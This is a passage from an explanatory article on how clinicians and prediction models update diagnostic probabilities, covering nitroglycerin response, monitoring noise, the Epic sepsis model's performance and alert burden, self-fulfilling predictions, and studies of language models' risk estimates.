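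Patients may also report improvement because they expect it (the placebo effect) or because they took a painkiller alongside the treatment. Both can happen whether or not the diagnosis is correct. The treatment can also relieve a different disease from the one the doctor suspects.

### Nitroglycerin and chest pain

Nitroglycerin widens blood vessels, and doctors use it to relieve angina, the chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries. Many doctors have taken relief after a dose as a sign that the pain comes from the heart. *Chest pain in emergency department patients* (Steele, McNaughton and colleagues, 2006) tested this belief at a Californian hospital in 270 patients whose first electrocardiogram did not show a heart attack. Staff gave each patient up to three doses under the tongue, five minutes apart. Relief meant a fall of at least three points on a ten-point pain scale, or no remaining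 pain if it had started at three or below. Heart tests then determined whether the pain was cardiac.

| Response | Cardiac pain | Non-cardiac pain | Share with cardiac pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | 60 | 117 | 34% |
| No relief | 23 | 70 | 25% |
| All patients | 83 | 187 | 31% |

Relief occurred in 72% of patients with cardiac pain and 63% of the others. Its likelihood ratio was about 1.1, with a confidence interval that included 1. A doctor who sent patients home because they felt relief would have missed 20 of the 35 heart attacks that blood tests revealed.

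HCPLive's *Can chest pain relief by nitroglycerin predict active CAD* offers two explanations for why nitroglycerin relieves chest pain in patients with healthy hearts. The drug also treats spasm of the oesophagus, another common cause of chest pain, and its placebo effect may be large because it is usually the first thing emergency staff give. Morphine could also explain the relief, and some patients in an earlier study had received both drugs. This is unlikely in the Californian study, because nurses normally could not get morphine from the locked dispensing system until after the three doses of nitroglycerin.

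Other studies had similar results. *Diagnostic accuracy of nitroglycerine as a 'test of treatment'* (2012) combined five of them and found a sensitivity of 52% and a specificity of 49%, which gives a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. In one earlier study, summarised by BestBETs in *Response to Nitroglycerin Does Not Predict Cardiac Chest Pain*, relief was slightly less common in patients with active coronary disease (35%) than in those without it (41%). Glasziou and colleagues had originally listed a specificity of 69–71% for nitroglycerin, which a reader disputed in BMJ's *Response to Nitro has No Predictive Value* (2011).

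The evidence comes from emergency patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. According to Pulse, the 2012 review's researchers accepted that it did not extend to primary care. They also called for studies of pain that recurs with exertion, where a patient can compare many episodes with and without the drug. In the Californian study, "non-cardiac" meant that tests had found nothing wrong with the heart, which does not fully rule out heart disease. Some patients may therefore have been misclassified, but only extensive misclassification could hide a strong likelihood ratio.

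### When to reassess

The likelihood ratio of a response depends on when the doctor checks for it. Hardly anyone has improved on the first day, and nearly everyone has after two weeks. The table extends the invented example, starting from 33% each time.

| Day | Improved: with infection / without | Estimate if improved | Estimate if not improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% / 10% | 43% | 32% |
| 3 | 70% / 35% | 50% | 19% |
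| 7 | 90% / 60% | 43% | 11% |
| 14 | 97% / 90% | 35% | 13% |

With these rates, improvement is most informative on day 3, when the antibiotic has helped most infected women but few of the others have recovered on their own. Failure to improve is most informative on day 7. On day 1 it is almost uninformative, so a drug's failure to work overnight gives a doctor little reason to change the diagnosis. A quick response is not always specific to one diagnosis. Investigators recorded relief within five minutes of each dose of nitroglycerin, but this did not distinguish heart problems from oesophageal ones.

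For chronic conditions, doctors can start and stop the treatment several times and see whether the symptoms change in response. Doctors call this an n-of-1 trial because it has only one patient. Glasziou and colleagues describe a patient who thought theophylline was making their asthma worse. Three periods on the drug and three on placebo confirmed this. Repeating the treatment and comparing it with a placebo make it less likely that natural recovery or expectation explains the result. The method doesn't work for the woman with urinary symptoms, because once she has recovered she has no symptoms left to treat.

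### Telling real change from noise in monitoring

Once a patient is on long-term treatment, doctors use each check-up to judge whether the condition has changed since the last one. Glasziou, Irwig and colleagues found that a single cholesterol measurement can easily be 0.8 mmol/L above or below the patient's usual level, while the average level of treated patients rose by only about 0.03 mmol/L a year. If a patient's true level on treatment was 4.5 and the doctor would act above 5.0, testing after one year would produce 16 false alarms for every real rise above 5.0. After five years, there would be about one false alarm for every real rise. They suggest that retesting every three to five years may be enough for patients who take their tablets and have responded well.

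*Long term monitoring in patients receiving treatment to lower blood pressure* (Keenan, Hayen and colleagues, 2009) found a similar pattern in 1,709 patients who had had a stroke or a brief loss of blood supply to the brain. The table shows its estimates for patients whose true systolic pressure (the upper number) starts at 130 on treatment, with 140 as the level for action. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

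| Months since first reading on treatment | Truly at 140 or above | Measured at 140 or above | Share of high readings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 16.8% | 1% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 19.0% | 14% |
| 21 | 17.5% | 24.5% | 50% |
| 33 | 19.7% | 25.6% | 55% |

High readings are only slightly more common after 21 months than after six, but they are much more likely to be real. This is mainly because more patients' blood pressure has had time to rise, which raises the pretest probability. The test has improved little, with the likelihood ratio of a high reading rising from about 3.4 to 4.7 on these figures. An early high reading is therefore a reason to measure again before changing the dose. Keenan and colleagues suggest a series of repeat measurements close together. Averaging reduces noise but does not remove it. Irwig and colleagues calculate that if three cholesterol measurements before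 a change of diet and three after it have the same average, the 80% confidence interval for the true change still runs from a 4% rise to a 9% fall.

An individual's response to a drug is even harder to judge. In the cholesterol trial, the variance of the change after six months was 0.42 in the placebo group and 0.56 in the pravastatin group. Three quarters of the variation in apparent response would therefore have occurred without the drug. Glasziou, Irwig and colleagues use the remaining 0.14 to estimate that the true fall was between 0.42 and 1.90 mmol/L in 95% of patients. They could separate response from noise because they had thousands of patients on placebo. A doctor who sees a small fall in one patient can't tell from that result alone whether the drug works poorly or the measurement happened to be high.

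### Whether the diagnosis was right and whether the risk is lower

When the woman recovers, the probability that she had an infection rises from 33% to 43%, while the probability that she still has one falls. A single updated "risk of infection" can't express both changes. If her doctor records that antibiotics cleared a urinary infection, the doctor who sees her the next time she has symptoms may treat the earlier infection as confirmed and start from too high an estimate. A urine culture taken before treatment would be much better evidence of whether she had an infection than her recovery is.

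Relief after nitroglycerin does not establish that the danger has passed. HCPLive reports that relief did not predict how patients fared over the next four months. In the Californian study, three of the 177 patients with relief died, as did six of the 93 without it, but these deaths are too few to settle the question.

A good outcome after preventive treatment is weak evidence that the original risk estimate was right or that the treatment helped. If a man with a 20% ten-year risk of a heart attack takes a statin and stays well, both may be true, but four out of five such men would have stayed well without the drug. The same ambiguity affects predictive models trained on treated patients.

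A poor response may also mean that the patient isn't taking the treatment. Bell, Kirby and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring adherence to drug treatment by using change in cholesterol concentration*, used the same cholesterol trial to test how well blood tests detect this. The placebo group represented patients who take no tablets. After a year, LDL cholesterol (the main target of statins) had risen in 50% of the placebo group and 6% of the pravastatin group, so a rise has a likelihood ratio of about 8 for taking no tablets. If a quarter of patients have stopped their tablets, a patient whose LDL has not changed has a 67% probability of being one of them. Skipped doses are harder to detect. If the probability that a patient takes less than 80% of the tablets starts at 25%, even a large LDL fall of 1.5 mmol/L lowers it only to 16%. Bell and colleagues therefore recommend the blood test only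 as a supplement to a careful conversation with the patient.

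## How predictive models update a patient's risk

The woman with urinary symptoms gets a new risk estimate when a test result arrives or she calls her doctor. A predictive model may update a hospital patient's estimate every 15 minutes. Many of these models estimate the risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths from sepsis, so hospitals want a warning before the damage is obvious.

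Epic Systems, a US electronic health record company, supplies a sepsis model with its software. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. According to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second of its two versions in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

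### From the record to the alert

The model takes its inputs from the patient's electronic record. For the second version, Dutta and colleagues list age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, drugs given, procedures and previous use of health care. A series of small decision trees combines these inputs, each tree correcting errors left by the ones before it. The output is a score from 0 to 100 that ranks patients by risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

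Developers train the model on past hospital stays in which they know whether and when sepsis began. Epic used a consensus definition called Sepsis-3, which requires that the patient's organ function worsened by at least two points on a standard scale and that staff suspected an infection. Records don't store suspicion directly, so researchers infer it when a patient had both a culture of blood or another body fluid and antibiotics. Whether a patient counts as having sepsis therefore depends partly on what the doctors did.

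Developers also choose a prediction window, the period after each score in which the event must occur for a warning to count as correct. CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital patients, uses the previous 24 hours of data to predict deterioration in the next 24. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) defines deterioration as a cardiac arrest, a call to the rapid response team, sepsis, a transfer to intensive care or death. The window affects a model's measured performance. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, individual scores from the second Epic version had an AUROC of 0.86 for sepsis within four hours and 0.76 for sepsis at any later point in the stay.

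The model calculates each new score from whatever the patient's record contains at that moment. If a nurse enters a heart rate at 14:05, it can change the score at 14:15, but a heart rate that the nurse notices and doesn't enter cannot affect the score. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. This left 10% to 30% of sepsis patients in the four health systems without a usable score before their sepsis began.

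The hospital then sets an alert threshold. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The same score can mean different things at different hospitals, because hospitals can retrain the model on their own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have needed a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37. At those thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

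The hospital must also decide who receives the alert and what that person should do. A nurse might check the patient at the bedside, or a doctor might have to confirm or reject the suspicion of sepsis on screen.

### Recalculating a score or modelling the patient's course

A physician who follows Bayes' rule starts from the previous estimate, whereas a model that reruns on new data calculates a new score from the current inputs, using the same formula as before. The previous score is not usually one of those inputs, so it doesn't anchor the new one. The model can also avoid double counting fever and a fast heartbeat, because the developers fit all the inputs together and the formula can give the heartbeat less weight when the temperature is high.

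The weakness of this approach is that the patient's history affects the estimate only if an input records it. Blood lactate, for example, tends to rise when the body's tissues are short of oxygen. Suppose two patients both have a level of 3 mmol/L at noon, but at six in the morning one had a level of 5 and the other 1.5. The first is probably recovering and the second getting worse, but a model that uses only the latest value treats them alike. Developers can add the change since the last test as another input, but they have to decide in advance which changes matter and over what period.

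In landmarking, the developers choose several points in the hospital stay, such as 6, 12 and 24 hours after admission. At each point, they keep only the patients who are still in hospital and have not yet had the event, and relate their history so far to what happens over a set period, such as the next eight hours. The model can then give the same finding a different weight at different times. For example, a lactate of 3 may be less worrying on arrival than after a day of treatment.

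A joint model describes the patient's course directly. One part estimates the true path of a measurement over time and treats each reading as that true level plus random error. The other part links the path to the event:

event rate at time t = baseline rate at time t × exp(a × true level at time t)

If a is 0.5, a patient whose true lactate is 2 mmol/L higher than another's has an event rate about 2.7 times as high. Because the model separates the true level from the error, one odd reading moves the estimate less than a run of high readings does. A doctor applies the same principle by repeating a blood pressure measurement before changing the dose. The model requires assumptions about the shape of the path and the size of the errors, which become hard to specify and check when there are dozens of inputs.

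None of these methods determines what the estimate refers to. All three can give misleading results if the record reflects decisions doctors have already made.

### When the score repeats the doctor's own suspicion

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics, and the patient's risk score rises fifteen minutes later. If the model uses those orders as inputs, the rise may reflect only the doctor's own suspicion. The doctor would then be counting the same evidence twice if they treated the higher score as a new test result.

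*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the first Epic version's accuracy came from such information. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to three points in the stay. They counted a score of 6 or more, the hospital's own threshold, as an alert.

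| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors had acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Some reports mistook the AUROC values in the first column for other measures. Becker's Hospital Review wrote that the model's accuracy dropped to 62%, and a 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, took 87% to be the share of high-risk patients identified. The share of cases the model caught fell much further than the AUROC, from 79% to 20%.

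Besides leaked suspicion, the fall could reflect how little information the record contains early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 at the time of the first sepsis-related order and 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so more than half of the Epic model's fall of 0.15 could have come from having to predict earlier with less data. The rest fits the researchers' explanation that suspicion leaked into the model, and they point out that its first version used antibiotics as an input.

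An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published positive effects on patients. One of these studies, by Cull and colleagues, found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced an alert. Dutta and colleagues consider the study prone to bias. It compared periods before and after the alert and identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who look harder for sepsis record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate among recorded cases even if no more patients survive.

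Models may learn to predict an event that occurs after clinicians would want to start treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before sepsis onset as defined by Sepsis-3. A model that predicts this onset three hours ahead would have warned them four hours after they wanted to treat. However, clinicians might be slower on a busy ward, since those reading a case in a survey already know that it deserves attention.

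### When the model learns from treated patients

Treatment also affects the outcomes in a model's training data. Suppose patients with certain findings have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment and a 10% risk with it. If a hospital has always treated such patients, 10% of those in its records deteriorated, so a model trained on those records estimates their risk at 10%. This estimate is well calibrated as long as doctors keep treating them. But if a physician sees the estimate, concludes that a patient is safe and withholds treatment, that patient's risk is 40%.

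Treatment for a future event is justified when the patient's risk without treatment exceeds a threshold, which is the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. Here, treatment prevents three quarters of events. If it also causes an equally bad complication in 9% of patients, the threshold is 0.09 / 0.75, or 12%. The patient's risk without treatment is 40%, so the physician should treat. A physician who compared the threshold with the model's 10% would wrongly decide not to.

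The model's estimate also depends on local treatment practices. If doctors had treated only 80% of these patients, chosen without regard to how ill they were, the recorded risk would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore train models that give different estimates, even though each model would be well calibrated at its own hospital.

Adding treatment as an input does not solve the problem, because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose they treat severely ill patients, whose risk falls from 40% to 10%, and leave mildly ill patients untreated at a risk of 5%. Unless the other inputs capture the difference in severity, the model will predict twice the risk for treated patients as for untreated ones. This prediction is correct for the hospital's patients, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to treat would stop giving a treatment that works.

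### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model can also cause the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to accurate models. An invented example shows how a model can be both accurate and harmful.

A hospital gives intensive treatment to 200 patients with a serious illness. Fifty of the 100 frail patients die, as do 20 of the other 100. A model trained on these patients correctly predicts a 50% risk of death for frail patients and a 20% risk for the others. The hospital then decides that treatment is futile for anyone with a predicted risk above 40%. The next 100 frail patients no longer receive the treatment, and 80 of them die.

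| | Deaths among 100 frail patients | Deaths among 100 others | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 50 | 20 | 0.66 |
| Frail patients untreated | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |

Thirty more people have died, yet the model now appears to discriminate better because frail patients die much more often than the others. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would think the model had improved. A calibration check would reveal the change at first, since 80% of the frail patients died when the model had predicted 50%. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new deaths, the model will predict 80% and match the outcomes again, and the new figure will seem to confirm that the frail patients were beyond help.

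The error can go in the other direction when an alert works. If 40 of 100 flagged patients would have deteriorated and prompt treatment prevents this in 30 of them, only 10 deteriorate. An evaluator who counts outcomes will record 90 false alarms, although 30 of those alerts were correct.

Sepsis models can also be self-fulfilling, because the Sepsis-3 definition requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient moves closer to meeting the definition, whether or not there is an infection. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured after the second version of Epic's model went live. However, they found no change in the rate of sepsis at the four health systems, all of which had already used alerts from the first version. Researchers can avoid the problem by running a model silently, without showing clinicians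 its scores.

### Estimating the risk under a specified treatment

A physician deciding whether to treat a patient needs two risk estimates, one with treatment and one without. In the example of the treated patients, these are 10% and 40%. An ordinary predictive model is instead designed to estimate the risk under whatever mix of treatments similar patients received in the past.

The hospital that always treated can't recover the 40% untreated risk from its own records, however many patients they contain, because every patient in them was treated. It needs outside evidence, such as a randomised trial. If a trial shows that the treatment prevents three quarters of events, the untreated risk is 10% / (1 − 0.75) = 40%, assuming the treatment works as well in the hospital's patients as it did in the trial. When the records do include untreated patients, researchers can compare them with similar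 treated ones, but the comparison is fair only if the records contain doctors' reasons for treating some patients and not others. A doctor's bedside impression is often one of those reasons, and it is often missing from the records.

The treatment also needs an exact description. "With antibiotics" might mean antibiotics now, within six hours, or only if the patient's blood pressure falls, and the risk may differ for each. Without this detail, a physician can't use the estimate to judge how delaying them would affect the patient's risk.

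### How the Epic sepsis model has performed

In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 7% of the stays. The AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of the cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. A later analysis of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that results for several Epic models were lower and more variable than the company's own.

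The second version, released in 2022, is clearly better. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 encounters between 2023 and 2025. All four health systems had first retrained it on their own patients. The table uses the highest score in each stay. The last two columns also use a threshold that catches 60% of cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians acted | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Median warning before sepsis criteria |
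|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 2.2% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The first version ran silently on the same patients and reached an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.84. The fourth column shows results from the kind of test that the first version had failed in Michigan, which excludes scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Excluding those scores lowered the second version's AUROC by at most 0.03. Its median warning time before clinicians acted ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours in Michigan.

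Dutta and colleagues found a less clear-cut result in 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in 2024. They trained the second version locally and ran it silently. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they excluded scores recorded after the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate order. They conclude that performance did not drop significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. This is hard to accept without qualification, because in the earlier Michigan study a lactate order was the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in 47% of cases. Another measure, which averages the share of correct alerts over all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the lactate analysis. Sepsis was probably more common among the patients who remained in that analysis,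 so the two AUROCs may not be strictly comparable.

The overall AUROC also includes many easy cases, since about two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Staff watch these patients for days, and the model ranks them less accurately because most of them are already ill.

The result also depends on the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition US hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under the definition the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance. Under the first definition, 1.2% of encounters counted as sepsis, compared with 2.0% under the second and 2.9% under Sepsis-3.

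### What the alerts cost in staff time

Dutta and colleagues found that, at the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 19% of encounters without sepsis. An alert therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 4.3, which is respectable for a single test. But only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so an alert raised the probability of sepsis to 11%. Live alerts would have flagged about 250 encounters a day across the nine hospitals during the five-and-a-half-month study, and fewer than 30 of those involved sepsis. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts but misses more cases, and no threshold produced alerts that were correct more than half the time.

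An 11% probability of sepsis can justify some responses and not others. A brief bedside check does little harm, so a low probability is enough to justify it. Giving antibiotics to every flagged patient would mean eight unnecessary courses for each patient with sepsis.

Counting each patient once also understates the work, because the model scores each patient repeatedly. Tuttle and colleagues compared two ways of evaluating the model's second version in 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in Massachusetts. The model ran without showing clinicians its scores, and the hospitals had not retrained it on their own patients.

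| Method | AUROC | Correct alerts | False alerts for each correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score for each patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Scores every hour, checked against the next eight hours | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

The first method favours the model. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarm. Patients without sepsis mostly leave within hours, so they have less time to trigger a false alarm. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences. It resembles landmarking, since each hour is a new starting point for patients who are still at risk. The figure of 0.62 may not apply to hospitals that have retrained the model. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores with a 12-hour window, though they did not average the results hour by hour. Even in that study, staff would have handled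 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. Counting sepsis at any later time in the stay reduced the number to between four and eight.

Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it first appears. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. In the Tufts data, the same silence lowered the AUROC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that early false alarms are common in patients who go on to develop sepsis, so the silence that follows can hide the alert that would have mattered. A hospital could instead mute an alert only until the score rises further or a new abnormal result arrives, but neither study tested this.

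Clinicians who receive too many false alarms stop responding to them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023. Clinicians responded far more often to TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes its use in five hospitals, where it screened 469,419 encounters and produced 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 encounters. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. In that study, TREWS issued an alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This makes an alert more likely to be correct but gives clinicians less early warning.

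### Whether patients do better

A model can predict deterioration accurately without changing patients' outcomes. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review, describes a randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues in a US hospital between 2007 and 2011. The alerts were highly specific for death and transfer to intensive care, but patients whose alerts went to the nurse manager in real time were no less likely to die or need intensive care than patients whose alerts did not.

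TREWS required more work from clinicians, who had to open a page in the record and evaluate the alert. In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a study of its use in more than 590,000 encounters. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. Nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response, although some later articles call the study a trial. Clinicians may have responded faster when the signs of sepsis were plain, or when the ward was quiet enough to give every patient better care. Patients with unusual symptoms may have had both a slower response and a worse prognosis. Adjusting for recorded differences reduces this bias but can't account for causes missing from the record.

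*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in a Thai emergency department in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a meta-analysis, found lower mortality with automated sepsis alerts, but the effect was weaker in intensive care than in emergency departments and general wards. Intensive care units already monitor patients closely, so alerts have less to add. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study suggesting better outcomes with the Epic model, the before-and-after comparison by Cull and colleagues.

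The CONCERN trial had a stronger design, in which Rossetti and colleagues randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units in four US hospitals to show the CONCERN score or to give usual care. Each site took part for a year between 2020 and 2022, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. On units that showed the score, a green, yellow or red icon appeared beside each name on the patient list and was updated hourly. Doctors and nurses could click on the icon for details, but it did not interrupt them or require a response. The hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help.

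| Outcome | Effect of CONCERN (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 36% lower risk (22% to 47% lower) |
| Sepsis | 7.5% lower risk (1% to 14% lower) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 25% higher risk (9% to 43% higher) |
| Length of stay | 9% shorter (7% to 10% shorter) |

The increase in transfers may be part of the benefit, since patients who reach intensive care earlier may survive more often. But the way the trial counted deaths makes the 36% hard to interpret. In the preprint's analysis, follow-up ended at a patient's first adverse event, so a patient who moved to intensive care and died there would count as a transfer and not as a death. By this count, 181 patients died in the CONCERN group and 265 under usual care, or 0.5% and 1.0% of stays. Because CONCERN increased transfers, some of the difference could come from uncounted deaths after a transfer. Comparing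 all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer or other adverse event, would show whether it does. These figures come from the preprint, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the final paper appeared in Nature Medicine.

The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any adverse event. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss such orders earlier, more of the patients likely to die would have been excluded from the CONCERN group. Neither problem shows that the benefit is false, and an effect this large could remain after accounting for both.

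CONCERN deliberately uses the clinical suspicion that spoiled the first Epic version. Nurses who worry about a patient check more often and write more comments, frequently before the vital signs change. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that other staff rarely read these entries. The model turns the pattern into a coloured icon that the whole team can see. A red icon is new evidence for a doctor who has not spoken to the nurse. If the nurse has just told the doctor about the same worry, the icon may add little, and the doctor should not count it as a second opinion.

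## How language models revise their estimates as evidence arrives

A sepsis model calculates each score afresh from the record, whereas a language model that follows a patient through a conversation usually rereads its own earlier answers at each step. If it put the risk at 70% in the morning, its input in the afternoon includes that figure along with the new test results. Early comparisons with physicians looked at how well a model revises an estimate after a single test and did not examine the effect of its earlier answers.

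### GPT-4 on the survey cases

In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023), Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the four cases and the question with supplied numbers from Morgan and colleagues' US survey. They ran each one 100 times, because the model's answers vary, and compared the results with those of the 553 practitioners. The table shows GPT-4's average error in percentage points, with the practitioners' error in brackets.

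| Case | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 39.5 (47.3) | 38.5 (38.4) | 10.7 (39.5) |
| Breast cancer | 1.2 (8.3) | 4.4 (47.5) | 0.2 (11.2) |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 1.3 (11.8) | 56.5 (56.2) | 4.0 (8.6) |
| Urinary tract infection | 26.2 (32.2) | 87.8 (62.2) | 7.3 (11.8) |
| Supplied numbers | – | 0.04 (74.4) | 0 (22.9) |

GPT-4's estimates had less error than practitioners' after negative results in all five cases. After positive results, they were more accurate in two cases, about as accurate in two and less accurate in one. In that last case, a man had bacteria in his urine but no symptoms. Some practitioners recognised that he had no real infection, while GPT-4 apparently treated the label "urinary tract infection" in the question as correct.

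GPT-4 can have a smaller error without revising its estimates better. In the pneumonia case, its median fell from 72% to 25% after a negative X-ray, while a likelihood ratio of 0.33 would have lowered it only to 46%. GPT-4 lowered its estimate too far, which happened to offset a starting estimate that was much too high. In the cardiac case, it started at a reasonable 3%, but a positive stress test raised its median to 69%, when the evidence supported about 6–8%. A negative test also raised the median, from 3% to 5%.

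GPT-4's advantage also came partly from consistency. In the urinary case, its median starting estimate of 26% was further from the evidence than the practitioners' 20%, but its average error was smaller because its answers varied less. A hundred runs of one model will agree with each other more than 553 people do. In Healio's *Artificial intelligence accurately estimates diagnosis probabilities*, Rodman said the model's method was more like a person's spot judgement than an epidemiologist's calculation.

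*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with o1-preview, a later OpenAI model. The model's estimates were similar to GPT-4's except for the stress test, where they were closer to the evidence. The paper also compared the full version, o1, with two attending physicians on 79 real emergency cases at three stages. o1's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. At that stage it named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 65.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% for the better physician. By admission the figures were 79.7% and 75.9%.

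In a later study, researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 models 29 standard cases in sequence during 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing possible diagnoses. These results are compatible with the earlier study's, despite seeming to point the other way, because the later study scored answers against a medical manual, and a model can fall short of a manual while still doing better than physicians. Neither study shows whether a model changes its probabilities by the right amount.

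### When the input includes the model's own estimate

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested how a language model revises its risk estimates as evidence arrives. They selected 2,000 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records. Half started invasive mechanical ventilation between 12 and 72 hours after admission to intensive care. Each was matched with a patient who did not need ventilation and who was of the same sex, a similar age and in the same type of unit. At 6, 12, 18 and 24 hours after admission, the model estimated the probability of ventilation within the next 24 hours. The researchers used only the 6,580 snapshots from before ventilation began.

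The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. It estimated the risk at each snapshot from two versions of the input. One contained only the patient's vital signs, oxygen supply and laboratory values. The other added its assessment from the previous snapshot, including its estimate and the evidence it had listed for and against, with an instruction to keep or revise that assessment. A patient's first snapshot has no previous assessment, so the comparison covers only the 4,580 later snapshots.

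Zeng and Zhang then repeated the experiment with a separate sample of 2,000 patients and a different event, the start of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

| Effect of adding the previous assessment | Ventilation | Vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Error increased | 46.2% of later snapshots | 46.7% |
| Error decreased | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| No change | 23.5% | 24.5% |
| Average change in the estimate | 9.5 points higher | 10.0 points higher |
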